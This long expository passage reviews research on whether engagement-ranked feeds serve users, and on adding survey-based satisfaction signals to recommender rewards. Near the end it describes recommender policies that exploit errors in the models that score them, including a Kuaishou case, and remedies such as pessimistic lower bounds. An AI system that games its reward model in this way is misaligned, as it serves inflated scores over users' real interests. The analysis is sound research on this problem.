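Experiments inside Twitter had already shown that people spend more time on the site with the ranked timeline than with the chronological one. For political tweets, ranking therefore went with more engagement and lower stated preference, which is the harmful case if stated preference is a proxy for what users value. For tweets overall, both rose, although an effect of 0.06 is barely noticeable. Since the overall rating rose while the political rating fell, the algorithm must have either found non-political tweets that people liked better or changed the proportion of political ones.

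The rise in anger doesn't prove that the feed served readers badly, because people sometimes want to read things that make them angry, such as posts about an injustice they care about. But readers didn't generally welcome the angrier political tweets, since they rated them below the chronological ones.

The audit captured a single moment and didn't measure wellbeing. Its participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. People also tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, so the chronological timeline used as the baseline already reflects some of the algorithm's influence. The comparison may therefore understate the algorithm's total effect.

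### Ranking the same tweets by what people wanted

Milli and colleagues then used the same data to test a ranking based on what people said they wanted to see. For each person, they pooled the roughly twenty tweets from both timelines, scored the person's answers as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. The resulting timeline contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's, and its tweets were less partisan and less hostile.

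The drawback is that nearly all of the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side became rarer, but hostility towards the other side remained about as common. Readers' views of the two sides after reading this selection did not differ significantly from their views after reading Twitter's own. Asking people what they want to see can therefore produce a feed that is more pleasant but also more one-sided.

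Because there were only three possible answers, many tweets tied, and the researchers tried breaking ties in favor of tweets that didn't express out-group hostility. This greatly reduced hostile tweets without increasing the share from the reader's own side. A platform could also choose from far more than twenty tweets, including civil ones from opponents, which were scarce in this pool. But nobody used either of the new timelines, so we don't know whether people would have stayed on the site as long, or whether they would still have approved of their choices a month later.

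### Time that people would rather not spend

People can want to see every item in a feed and still regret the total time they spent on it. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, measured this regret by letting people restrict their own future use. They recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and recorded how long each spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, all of which participants found especially tempting.

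A randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for each app. Changes took effect only the next day, and in most cases people could not immediately override a limit they had reached, so the limits were set by something like the reflective self of the two-selves model. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. On average, use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks.

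A separate, randomly assigned offer paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. They reduced their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. This persistence is evidence of habit, meaning that using the apps today increases the desire to use them tomorrow.

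Habit makes poor self-control more harmful, because an unwanted hour of use now leads to more use later. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song fitted a model that includes both effects. It implies that people would use these apps 48 minutes (31%) less per day if they had no self-control problems. This estimate depends on the form of the model, including an assumption that the limits removed self-control problems completely. If the limits removed only some of them, the true figure would be higher. On the other hand, the participants had volunteered for a study of phone use during the early months of the pandemic, and the surveys walked them through setting limits. *Digital addiction*, a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), still relies on the same experiment.

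The control group in this experiment underestimated its future use by only about 6 minutes a day, or 4%. People therefore seem to know roughly how much time they will spend. But to quit a site that makes them worse off, as users do in the two-selves model, they must also judge how valuable that time would be if they spent it on something else.

Both groups scored lower on an index of phone addiction, which included losing sleep and using the phone longer than intended. Those who received payments also scored higher on an index of wellbeing, mainly because they found it easier to concentrate. Their happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change significantly, even though they had gained almost an hour a day.

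The experiment didn't alter any recommendations, so it can't separate the effect of ranking from that of notifications, messages from friends or having a phone within reach. The list also includes web browsers, and much of what people do in a browser doesn't involve a recommender. The 31% figure covers a group of products, most of whose feeds relied on supervised prediction, so it doesn't directly measure what a reinforcement learner added on YouTube.

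### Six weeks without Facebook or Instagram

A much larger experiment measured how leaving a platform altogether affected mood. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all American adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. A random 27% received $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. The others received $25 to stay off for only the first week, so the experiment measures the effect of five extra weeks away.

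Afterwards, the researchers asked how often in the past four weeks people had felt happy, depressed or anxious, and combined the answers into an index. Mood improved by 0.060 standard deviations in the Facebook group and 0.041 in the Instagram group. The Facebook result is unlikely to be due to chance. The Instagram result is less certain because it is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the many other outcomes the experiment tested.

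These changes are small. For comparison, Allcott and colleagues cite a review in which psychological interventions improved people's emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations on average, more than four times the Facebook effect. But a small average improvement still matters if it applies to a very large number of people, and this one came from removing a service that many people used every day.

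Among participants who agreed to share their phone records, other apps took up most of the time freed from Facebook and all of the time freed from Instagram. The comparison is therefore largely between these platforms and other apps, and it doesn't measure what an evening asleep or with friends would have been worth.

The sample also leaves out people who would not give up their accounts for $25 a week. If they get the most out of Facebook, the average effect for all users could be smaller than 0.060, or even negative. The need for payment also complicates a simple account of revealed preference, since people wanted money to give up something whose absence slightly improved their mood. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone may keep Facebook for news of relatives and local events and consider that worth a little anxiety.

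As with the phone limits, this experiment tested whole products. Deactivation removed friends, groups and advertisements along with Meta's supervised ranking. To measure the ranking's effect, researchers have to change only the ranking.

### Changing the feed and keeping the platform

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternatives to the platforms' own rankings for up to six months around the 2024 American election. The 9,386 participants used Facebook, X and Reddit on their computers with a browser extension, which kept each platform's ranking for a control group and applied one of the alternatives for everyone else. Two alternatives moved constructive posts up, and one of them also moved insulting or outraged posts down. Two others replaced political posts, either with ones likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats or with ones that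 contradicted political stereotypes. The fifth added articles from reliable news sources. Language models or similar classifiers chose the posts, and none of the five rankings used reinforcement learning.

Averaged over the five, hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other shrank by 1.5 points. Use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. If X's ranking had already maximized people's time on the site, changing it for political reasons would have reduced that time. The increase suggests that at least one platform could have reduced polarisation without losing viewing time, although X may have been optimizing something other than minutes on a computer.

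Stray and colleagues also surveyed participants about their mental health and found no effect on wellbeing. People's reports of their recent experiences on the platforms became slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of the decline came from two feeds, one that added news and one that added posts challenging stereotypes. The added posts may have displaced posts from accounts that people had chosen to follow, or people may find such material unpleasant. A feed that improves political relations may therefore not be one that users prefer. Similarly, the feed that Milli's participants preferred wasn't better balanced. None of the five alternatives ranked posts by what users said they wanted, so the experiment didn't measure how much such a ranking would improve their experience.

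Stray and colleagues describe two other recent experiments on X, which had differing political results. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) moved polarising posts down for ten days and reduced the difference in warmth between the parties by 2.1 points. Gauthier and colleagues (2026) switched people between X's algorithmic and chronological feeds and found no change in hostility between the parties, with mixed results for engagement and political opinions. Earlier experiments at Meta also found that a chronological feed had no detectable effect on polarisation. These results don't contradict the Twitter audit, because a tweet can briefly make somebody think a little worse of their opponents without changing their attitude for long. However, they make it risky to add up the effects the audit measured for individual tweets.

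### Shopping, where personalisation seems to help

The best evidence that ranking by predicted behaviour benefits users comes from online shops. In *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, Donnelly and colleagues study a randomised experiment in which a large retailer replaced a uniform list of bestsellers with rankings tailored to each customer. Customers searched and bought more. Using a model of how people search, the researchers estimated that the personalised rankings substantially increased consumer surplus, the value buyers get from purchases beyond the price they pay. This increase occurred even though the algorithm also gave some weight to the retailer's profit.

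This estimate infers value from choices, but under the two-selves model, choices may not reflect what people value. The inference is safer for sofa purchases than for feed use, because buying a sofa costs money and usually takes some thought, and a disappointed customer can return it.

*Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) reports an experiment on 9 million customers of Wayfair, an American furniture retailer, that ran from January 2020 to December 2021. One group saw rankings based on their browsing history, and the other saw bestsellers. Customers who saw personalised rankings were 10% less likely to return what they had bought and 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same category.

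People decide whether to return a product after living with it, so the fall in returns is harder to attribute to impulse than a rise in clicks would be. Of all the measures in these studies, returns come closest to the survey the morning after. Both retail studies treat the algorithm as an ordinary personalisation system, and Wayfair's made predictions from browsing histories. Neither study tests a policy with a long horizon.

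Personalisation could still harm shoppers. Better matching could let sellers raise prices, and an experiment that randomises customers within one shop would miss this because both groups face the same sellers. People may also buy more furniture than they can afford, even if they are happy with each piece. But the results are good evidence against the idea that commercial personalisation usually works against the customer. A retailer's reward is also closer than a video site's to what its customers want. The retailer earns little from an extra hour of browsing that ends without a sale, whereas the video site can sell advertising during that hour.

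### Who watches extreme videos, and how they find them

Studies of what people watched on YouTube mostly don't support the claim that its recommendations led ordinary viewers to extreme political videos, which was for years the best-known accusation against the site. This is true at least for the period after YouTube changed its system in 2019 to recommend less "borderline" material.

For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) followed 1,181 Americans who let a browser extension record the videos they watched and the recommendations shown beside them from July to December 2020. Most of the viewing on extremist channels, and on "alternative" channels that give discredited views a hearing, came from a small group of people who had expressed strong racial or gender resentment in earlier surveys.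 They often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites. Among people who didn't subscribe to any of these channels, only 3% watched a video from one after YouTube recommended it.

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues treat this as a lower bound. Even 3% would be a large number of people if it held across YouTube's audience, and those most open to persuasion may have found these channels before 2019. Subscriptions can also depend on the recommender, since some people first hear of a channel through its suggestions.

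In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the effect of users' choices from the effect of the algorithm. They took viewing histories from 2021 and 2022 for 125 real users, most of them viewers of far-right channels. For each user, four automated accounts first watched the same 60 videos from that user's history. One account then watched the next 60 videos in the history, while the other three followed YouTube's recommendations, for example by watching the first video in the sidebar.

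The accounts that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the person had chosen, and the difference was greatest for the heaviest far-right viewers. When an account switched from far-right to moderate videos, far-right suggestions disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos, but lasted longer on the home page. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's own preferences mostly determine what they watch. But those preferences formed while the same people were using YouTube. The experiment shows where recommendations would lead people with their current tastes, but it doesn't show how those tastes developed.

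Studies using other methods also found small effects. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023) trained automated accounts on partisan videos and followed chains of recommendations. On a scale from −1 (far left) to +1 (far right), the average for the most right-wing accounts moved from 0.77 to 0.79, and for the most left-wing ones from −0.75 to −0.79. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), nearly 9,000 people chose videos on an imitation of YouTube. More partisan recommendations had no detectable short-term effect on their attitudes, although the study could not rule out slower effects or effects on a few vulnerable people.

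These studies come closer than the others to studying a system that uses reinforcement learning, although YouTube has not disclosed how much the 2019 policy contributed in the following years. The findings make a strong, general push towards extremism unlikely. They don't measure the value gap, though, because viewers can regret watching videos that aren't politically extreme, like the woman who spends her evening on crash compilations.

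### The dispute over adolescents

All the experiments on mood above involved adults, but most of the public debate is about teenagers. Allcott and colleagues report that one index of young people's emotional state fell by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022. The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt, among others, argue that social media is an important cause. Other researchers, including the psychologist Candice Odgers, reply that the associations between use and distress are small and mixed, and that unhappy young people may turn to social media more, which would produce a correlation even if the apps did no harm.

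More correlational studies are unlikely to settle this debate. A 2022 review already covered 226 of them. When Allcott and colleagues applied the usual non-experimental methods to participants in their own experiment, the estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low compared with the experimental results. If the same happens with teenagers, the correlations are weak evidence for either side.

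One of the stronger studies of harm used Facebook's gradual arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin found that students' mental health worsened when Facebook reached their college. The site had no news feed then, so ranking by engagement can't have been the cause. One possible explanation is that students compared themselves with others, which would continue even if the algorithm changed.

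In the deactivation experiment, the Instagram effect seemed to come mainly from women aged 18 to 24. This fits the concern about girls, but the researchers had not planned the comparison, and nobody under 18 took part. If the average Instagram effect of 0.041 applied to teenagers, it would be about a ninth of the decline since 2008. This could mean that Instagram explains little of the decline, or that giving up Instagram while all of one's friends stay on it has a different effect from growing up in a school where nobody has it. An experiment that pays individuals to leave can't test the second situation, and Allcott and colleagues list this among its limits.

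The two sides also sometimes answer different questions. Social media could severely harm a minority of adolescents, which would matter a great deal, even if its average effect were close to zero. The evidence doesn't establish that social media harms most adolescents or that it is safe for the most vulnerable, and legislators and courts have had to act in the meantime.

### How large a gap these results support

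For adults, the largest measured gap is in time. Judging by the limits they set for themselves, volunteers wanted to spend about a sixth less time on tempting apps, or nearly a third less when the estimate includes the effect of habit. The gap in mood is far smaller. Leaving a platform entirely improved mood by no more than about 0.06 standard deviations, and changing the feed made no detectable difference. People liked the tweets in an engagement-ranked timeline about as much as those in a chronological one, but they liked its political tweets less. Shoppers appear to be better off with personalised rankings.

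The small average effect on mood could hide a large effect on a minority of users. If leaving Facebook improved the mood of one user in ten by 0.6 standard deviations and did nothing for the rest, the average would be 0.06, the same as if every user had improved by 0.06. The exploratory results suggest looking first at people over 35 on Facebook and young women on Instagram, but a new experiment would have to confirm that the effects are larger in these groups.

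How well these results apply to reinforcement learning depends on the outcome measured. The Twitter result for political posts would probably hold in direction, though not necessarily in size, for a policy rewarded for the same replies and retweets. The figures for time and mood are harder to apply because they describe whole products. A policy with a horizon of weeks might show fewer infuriating posts because they drive people away, or it might learn to make use more habitual. Habit had a lasting effect in the payment experiment, where it kept use down for weeks after the payments ended. None of these experiments varied the horizon, so they can't show which effect would be stronger.

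## Putting survey answers and other signs of satisfaction into the reward

If behaviour doesn't show which videos people value, a company can ask them and train on the answers. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes how a Google team did this for a candidate generator on a large, unnamed commercial platform. The team included two designers of the policy that YouTube introduced in 2019. They kept that policy's algorithm, including the off-policy and top-K corrections, and changed the reward.

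### What two million answers showed

The platform picks an item from a user's recent history and asks her to rate it from one to five stars. The team gathered more than two million of these ratings and compared them with the completion ratio, the time a user spent on an item divided by the item's length.

Items with higher ratings had higher median completion ratios, so finishing a video is some evidence that the user liked it. But completion varied widely within each rating, and items with the same completion ratio had very different ratings. Two people might each watch 90% of a brake repair tutorial, and one might give it five stars because the fix worked while the other gives it two because it didn't. A reward computed from watch time would be the same for both. Some of this variation must be noise, since a person might give the same video four stars today and three tomorrow, but noise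 alone wouldn't explain why survey answers turned out to be useful in training.

Likes and dislikes are easier to collect than survey answers, but most users never press either button. Christakopoulou and colleagues preferred surveys because the platform shows them to all users uniformly.

### Predicting the missing answers

Users answer only about 2% of the surveys, and roughly one in every few thousand interactions has a rating. Adding ratings to the reward only where they exist would barely affect training, so the team trained a model to predict how each user would have rated each item, a technique called imputation.

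This model is another head on the policy network. It predicts the probability that the user would give an item four or five stars, using the policy's summary of the user and its embedding of the item. User studies had shown that people who gave those ratings were satisfied. As with the head that estimates the logging policy, the team blocked the new head's gradient from reaching the shared part of the network, so that a few ratings could not disturb what the policy had learned from far more clicks.

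Most of the ratings were high, so a model could look accurate by predicting that users are always satisfied. The team got the best predictions for users held out of training when it counted each unsatisfied answer three or five times. It then rescaled the predicted probabilities to match the proportions in the recorded answers.

Time spent on an item predicted its rating less well than the item's identity did. The user's history and context, without any information about the item, predicted ratings as well as the item's identity, its creator and the time spent on it combined. Using all of this information together gave the best predictions. Because the user's history predicted ratings so well, the results suggest that the model learns which users give high ratings as well as which items deserve them.

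### How the reward treats two videos

The reward for a recommendation became

reward = engagement × f(p),

where p is the predicted probability that the user is satisfied. The simplest choice is f(p) = p. The version that worked best also multiplied by p, but only when p was above 0.75, and otherwise set the reward to zero.

Suppose users watch video A, a crash compilation, for 10 minutes and are satisfied with probability 0.6. They watch video B, a repair tutorial, for 6 minutes and are satisfied with probability 0.9.

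| Reward | Video A | Video B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes alone | 10 | 6 | A |
| Minutes × p | 6.0 | 5.4 | A |
| Minutes × p² | 3.6 | 4.9 | B |
| Minutes × p, zero below 0.75 | 0 | 5.4 | B |

Plain multiplication still ranks A higher because users spend 67% longer on it, while B is only 50% more likely to satisfy them. Similarly, in the live results, multiplying by p reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement. Raising p to a power above 1 helped slightly, and the threshold helped much more.

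Above the threshold, though, minutes count much as they did before. A third video that users watch for 20 minutes, with p = 0.76, would get a reward of 15.2, almost three times the tutorial's, but at p = 0.74 it would get zero. The threshold may also work badly for people who seldom give high ratings. If few videos reach 0.75 for such a user, the policy gets little reward from what she watches and learns little about what she likes.

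A bad predictor could distort the policy's training, so the team began with engagement alone and added the satisfaction factor only once the predictions were good enough.

### The live test

The team compared the new reward with the old one in an A/B test that ran for more than a month on a fixed set of users.

| Outcome | How the team measured it | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied engagement | Model's prediction, combined with engagement | +0.23% |
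| Unsatisfying engagement | Model's prediction, combined with engagement | −0.93% |
| Five-star answers | Survey | +0.48% |
| One- and two-star answers | Survey | −1.89% |
| Likes | Users' actions | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | Users' actions | −1.11% |
| Dismissals | Users' actions | −3.03% |

The main metric, satisfied engagement, is partly a prediction. Too few people answered surveys to judge the policy by their answers alone, so Christakopoulou and colleagues used another model to predict a rating for everything users watched. This model had different inputs and a different design from the reward's model, which makes it less likely that the policy had merely learned to exploit the reward's model. But both models predict answers to the same survey, so a bias in those answers would affect both. The researchers call the second model's scores "ground truth", which overstates their reliability.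 They also found that predicting whether a user was satisfied worked better than predicting the exact rating, and they suspect this was because the metric's model had been trained in a similar way. Some of their design choices may therefore improve the metric more than users' actual satisfaction.

The changes in likes, dislikes and dismissals are better evidence because these are real user actions that the predictor did not use, and all three moved in the right direction by a statistically significant amount. The star ratings also improved, but the team does not say whether those changes were significant.

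The team doesn't report total engagement, so the results don't show whether the platform gave up any to achieve this. If all engagement is either satisfied or unsatisfying, the total rose as long as less than a fifth of it was unsatisfying at the start. All the effects are small, but the policy supplied only some of the candidates, as in the 2019 tests.

### Inferring value from "See less often"

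Twitter sent users notifications about tweets they might like, and users could reject any of these without answering a survey by clicking "See less often". In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) used this button to estimate how much evidence every other behaviour gives about value. They call clicking it an anchor, meaning a behaviour whose relation to value the designers are willing to assume. They assumed that nobody clicks "See less often" on a notification they value.

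As a simplified example, suppose users value half of their notifications and click "See less often" on 2% of all notifications, but never on ones they value. The click rate for notifications they don't value is then 4%. Suppose also that users click the button on 0.4% of the notifications they reply to. If the click rate for unvalued notifications is still 4% when users reply, then a tenth of the notifications with replies are unvalued. A reply therefore means a 90% chance that the user valued the notification.

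To do this for many behaviours at once, Milli and colleagues drew a Bayesian network, a diagram of which behaviours depend on which others. A user has to open a tweet before she can reply to it, for example. They made three assumptions about the anchor:

- whatever else a user has done, her chance of clicking "See less often" differs according to whether she values the notification;
- clicking it does not affect the other behaviours in the model;
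- once she has clicked it, the steps that led her there, such as opening the tweet, say nothing more about value.

Leaving a link out of the diagram can produce impossible probabilities. People often need to read a tweet before they can reject it. If users in the example clicked "See less often" on 6% of the notifications they opened, the same arithmetic would imply that 150% of opened notifications were unvalued, and the probability of value would be −50%. The simplest model had no links between behaviours, and nearly all its estimates were negative, so the researchers had to set them to zero. A second model included the required order of actions, but most behaviours still counted as evidence against value. The estimates became plausible only when the researchers added links from clicking and opening a notification to "See less often".

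| Behaviour | Estimated probability that the user valued the notification |
|---|---|
| Clicked it inside the app | 0.65 |
| Opened it from the phone's home screen | 0.69 |
| Watched the tweet's video | 0.77 |
| Followed a link in the tweet | 0.84 |
| Replied | 0.93 |
| Stayed on the tweet for more than 12 seconds | 0.95 |

The model also learned from combinations of signals. A long stay in the app meant more if the user had come in from the home screen (0.91) than if she was already in the app (0.64) and might have stayed anyway. The weighted sums that platforms normally use can't represent this dependence.

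Milli and colleagues did not report engagement, because a measure of value is supposed to differ from it. They turned to the standards for educational and psychological tests, which list five kinds of evidence that a measure is valid:

- the available behaviours are rich enough to capture value;
- people act for the reasons the designers suppose;
- the results fit together as theory predicts;
- the measure agrees with others, such as surveys;
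- using it has good consequences.

They checked only whether the results were consistent with each other, for instance whether a favourite counted for more than a click. Since they had revised the model until its results looked right, passing this check is fairly weak evidence. Comparing the results with survey answers would have been much more informative.

The method also needs an estimate of how often people open notifications they value. The researchers got it by comparing notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones an algorithm had chosen, assuming that users valued none of the random ones and half of the others. They warn that an algorithm trained to get clicks may get more of them for reasons other than value. The method would then count successful clickbait as valuable, the error it was meant to prevent.

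The figure for replies is also doubtful, because people reply to tweets that make them angry. Somebody enjoying an argument, or unable to leave one, is unlikely to click "See less often", so the button doesn't capture everything people later regret.

### Surveys and other signals in current systems

Surveys are now a normal part of ranking. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with people from seven large platforms, five of which already used models that predict survey answers about individual items. One platform put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at about 0.2. At that level, predictions are weak for any single video but can still help on average. If scores follow a bell curve, actual ratings for the 10% of videos with the highest predictions would average about a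 third of a standard deviation above the mean.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey in which randomly chosen viewers rate how well a video matches their interests, on a scale of 1 to 5. Meta trains a small model to predict these ratings from the main ranker's predictions of likes, shares and so on. Videos with high predicted ratings get a modest boost, and videos with low ones move down. The model's predictions that a video matches someone's interests are right 63.2% of the time, compared with 48.3% for Meta's earlier rules.

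*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kuaishou uses survey answers. The app asks viewers whether they are satisfied with a video, with the options yes, no and uncertain. It asks on about 0.5% of views and gets an answer less than 2% of the time, so it collects fewer than one answer per 10,000 views. To keep these few answers from being outweighed by behavioural data, the team gave them a small set of separate parameters that behavioural data cannot change. A further training objective pushes the main ranking to place the satisfying video higher when two videos received different answers. When tested on recorded answers, this ranking put a satisfying video first 47.7% of the time in one part of the app and 51.1% in another, compared with 44.6% and 44.9% for the team's own version of Google's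 imputation network.

In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, another team at Meta, asked people how likely they were to come back to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. The ranker boosts a video if the predicted probability of a positive answer is above 0.76 and demotes it if the probability is below 0.38.

| System | Length of test | Change in survey answers | Change in use |
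|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook Reels, interest match | Not given | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84% | Total engagement +5.2% |
| Kuaishou, satisfaction, two parts of the app | 7 days | Satisfied +0.93% and +0.53%, dissatisfied −0.65% and −1.13% | Watch time +0.56% and +0.46% |
| Meta, intent to return | 14 days | Not given | Sessions per user +0.03%, "not interested" clicks −2.6% |

Survey answers and engagement both improved on Reels and at Kuaishou. But companies tend to launch and publish changes that improve both, so we can learn little from these results about what a company does when the two conflict, as they do for videos A and B.

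Ranking for quality can reduce engagement at first but increase it later. According to Cunningham and colleagues, YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and exceeded that of a comparison group. At Facebook, users whose feeds had fewer quality rules were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. A company that judges changes by two-week tests could reject both kinds of quality rule even though they would eventually have increased use.

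Buttons like the one on Twitter remain a minor source of data, because at most a few percent of users touch most such controls. Still, when Facebook trained a model on clicks of the small "x" that hides a post and used its predictions in ranking, survey answers about whether posts were worth people's time improved by 3.3%. But some people hide or report posts to harm their authors, so not every click means the user disliked the post.

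Netflix builds its rewards from behaviour. Netflix (2024) warns that pushing click-through rates too far promotes clickbait, which may harm members' long-term satisfaction. Its engineers form a hypothesis about which actions reveal satisfaction, turn it into a new proxy reward, train a policy on that reward and run an A/B test. The reward can include actions a member takes long after the recommendation, because the system needs it only for training. Pinterest also uses behaviour when it rewards later saves and penalises quick exits. This approach avoids the problem of missing survey answers, but designers must again work out what the behaviour means.

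### Which question, and how much weight

Bakhshi and colleagues compared their survey question, which was about returning, with two others by adding the answers to each to a model that predicts whether a user will return the next day. Answers to their question raised the model's accuracy from 78.0% to 83.0%. Answers to the other two, which asked whether the video was worth the user's time and whether it matched the user's interests, made no significant difference.

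The team treats this as an advantage of its question, and it is one for predicting retention. But asking whether a video was worth someone's time gets much closer to what she values than asking whether she expects to return. Someone who returns out of habit could truthfully say that she is very likely to come back, so the question measures expected engagement. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish any longer-term value to users.

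Companies have chosen survey questions for their own convenience. Cunningham and colleagues write that several platforms tried different wordings to find questions whose answers agreed with quality scores they already had. Small changes in wording can change the answers a good deal. People answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make other people angry. The scale matters too, since people choose four or five on most five-point scales. YouTube has used a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with only one option below "good".

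The teams also disagree about how closely survey answers should match behaviour. Li and colleagues at Kuaishou take their answers to be reliable because satisfied viewers like and watch more than usual. Bakhshi and colleagues see the small overlap between their answers and engagement as a sign that the survey adds something new. Both arguments are reasonable up to a point, since answers that followed behaviour exactly would be useless and answers with no relation to it might be random.

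A survey question's effect depends on the weight its answers get in the final score, however good the question is. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues, 2024) describes how ShareChat, an Indian social media company, learns such weights automatically. The method picks the weights that most improve one overall goal, such as long-term retention or growth. With retention as the goal, a satisfaction signal would count only as far as it brought people back. To value satisfaction for its own sake, managers would have to decide how much retention they are willing to lose for it.

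### Who answers

A survey with a 2% response rate could easily mislead. Suppose satisfied users answer 3% of the time and unsatisfied users 1%. If the site asks 10,000 viewers of video A, of whom 6,000 are satisfied, it gets 180 satisfied answers and 40 unsatisfied ones. The apparent satisfaction rate is 82% for video A, when the true rate is 60%, and 96% for video B, when the true rate is 90%. Video A now passes the 0.75 threshold and earns 8.2 to B's 5.8, so the policy goes back to recommending the crash compilation.

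Christakopoulou and colleagues suspected something like this, because most of their ratings were high. They counted the unsatisfied answers several times over, which helped the model tell satisfied users from unsatisfied ones. This did not fix the problem, because they then rescaled the model's predictions to match the proportions of satisfied and unsatisfied users among people who had answered.

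The usual remedy is to weight the answers. Bakhshi and colleagues estimated how likely each person was to answer from their age, region, time on the platform and activity, and gave more weight to people who resembled those who didn't answer. Meta's Reels team does something similar. *USM* (2024) describes a survey model that includes a correction for bias. After the model launched on a platform, it reduced reports by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. Weighting works if people within each group answer at the same rate regardless of how they felt about the video. In the example they don't, and weighting by age or activity would leave the 82% unchanged.

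If the bias is the same for every video, the videos are still ranked correctly by satisfaction, and raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.9 would exactly correct the error in the example. Christakopoulou and colleagues tuned their threshold to the answers they had. A bias that differs between videos is harder to correct, and could arise if people who feel embarrassed about watching something choose not to rate it. A platform could check for this by paying a small random sample of users to answer every survey and comparing their answers with the voluntary ones.

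The timing of a survey also affects whose opinions it captures. Kuaishou surveys users only after they have watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video, so that they have something to judge, but this leaves out everyone who swiped away at once. Bakhshi and colleagues showed their survey whether or not users had watched the video, so they also got answers from people who had skipped it.

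### A good video can be part of a bad evening

Even perfect survey answers about every video would not measure what the user gave up to watch it, such as sleep. They also would not show whether she watched more than she wanted to overall. Each of the twenty videos she watched in an evening might deserve four stars, even if she had wanted to watch only five videos.

Rewarding wellbeing directly is much harder. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking usually move broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Such small effects are unsurprising, since leaving Facebook altogether improved mood by only 0.06 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.01 standard deviations would take around 160,000 answers in each group, so at a 2% response rate the company would have to ask eight million people per group. The largest platforms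 could do this before a major launch. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 about a large change to its feed and found no difference in wellbeing. But each experiment gives only one overall result, so a policy can't learn from it which videos did harm.

A reward needs a more frequent signal, and one option is to infer wellbeing from the log. In *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation*, Jain, Pitsko and colleagues (2025) built a recommender that gets extra reward for improving users' emotional state. They tested it only on simulated users and inferred emotions from engagement. They counted users as happy if they interacted often and watched steadily, and as stressed if they scrolled a lot but watched little. Under that definition, a system would earn part of its wellbeing reward by raising engagement.

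Surveys about a whole session are a more promising compromise, and participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop recommended them. Some platforms already ask people about their last visit when they next open the app. The answer could serve as a reward for the entire session, so a policy would gain nothing from showing twenty pleasant videos if the user felt the session was a waste of time. Users would give far fewer of these answers than ratings of single videos, and the reward from each answer would have to be divided somehow among many recommendations. The surveys would also miss people who regret a session enough to stop using the app.

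Narrow questions are also easier to act on than broad ones. For instance, workshop participants heard that a platform can reduce teenagers' unwanted contact from strangers even when it can't detectably improve their overall wellbeing.

### When the prediction becomes the target

A policy that seeks high predicted satisfaction will also favor videos that the predictor overestimates. Suppose 100 videos would each satisfy a user with probability 0.7, and the predictions are typically off by 0.1. The highest prediction would be about 0.95. The policy would choose that video, but the user would be no more likely to be satisfied with it than with any of the others. The overestimate grows as the policy searches more candidates. Kuaishou's OneRec team has seen a recommender exploit errors in a network that scored its engagement, and satisfaction scores are vulnerable to the same problem.

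New survey answers help correct the predictor, because users will give low ratings to a video it overrates. But at the rate Kuaishou collects them, a video with 100,000 views would get fewer than ten answers. For most videos, the predictor has to rely on what it learned from other videos, and its mistakes about unusual videos could last a long time.

Another defence is to be pessimistic about uncertain predictions. Jeunen and colleagues warn that maximising an estimate tends to select for its errors, so they instead maximise a lower bound, the estimate minus a margin for uncertainty. They apply this to the expected effect of new ranking weights, but it would suit satisfaction scores as well. A tutorial with a score of 0.90 and a margin of 0.02 would rank above an unfamiliar video with a score of 0.95 and a margin of 0.20. However, the policy would explore less and might neglect new videos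 that people would have liked.

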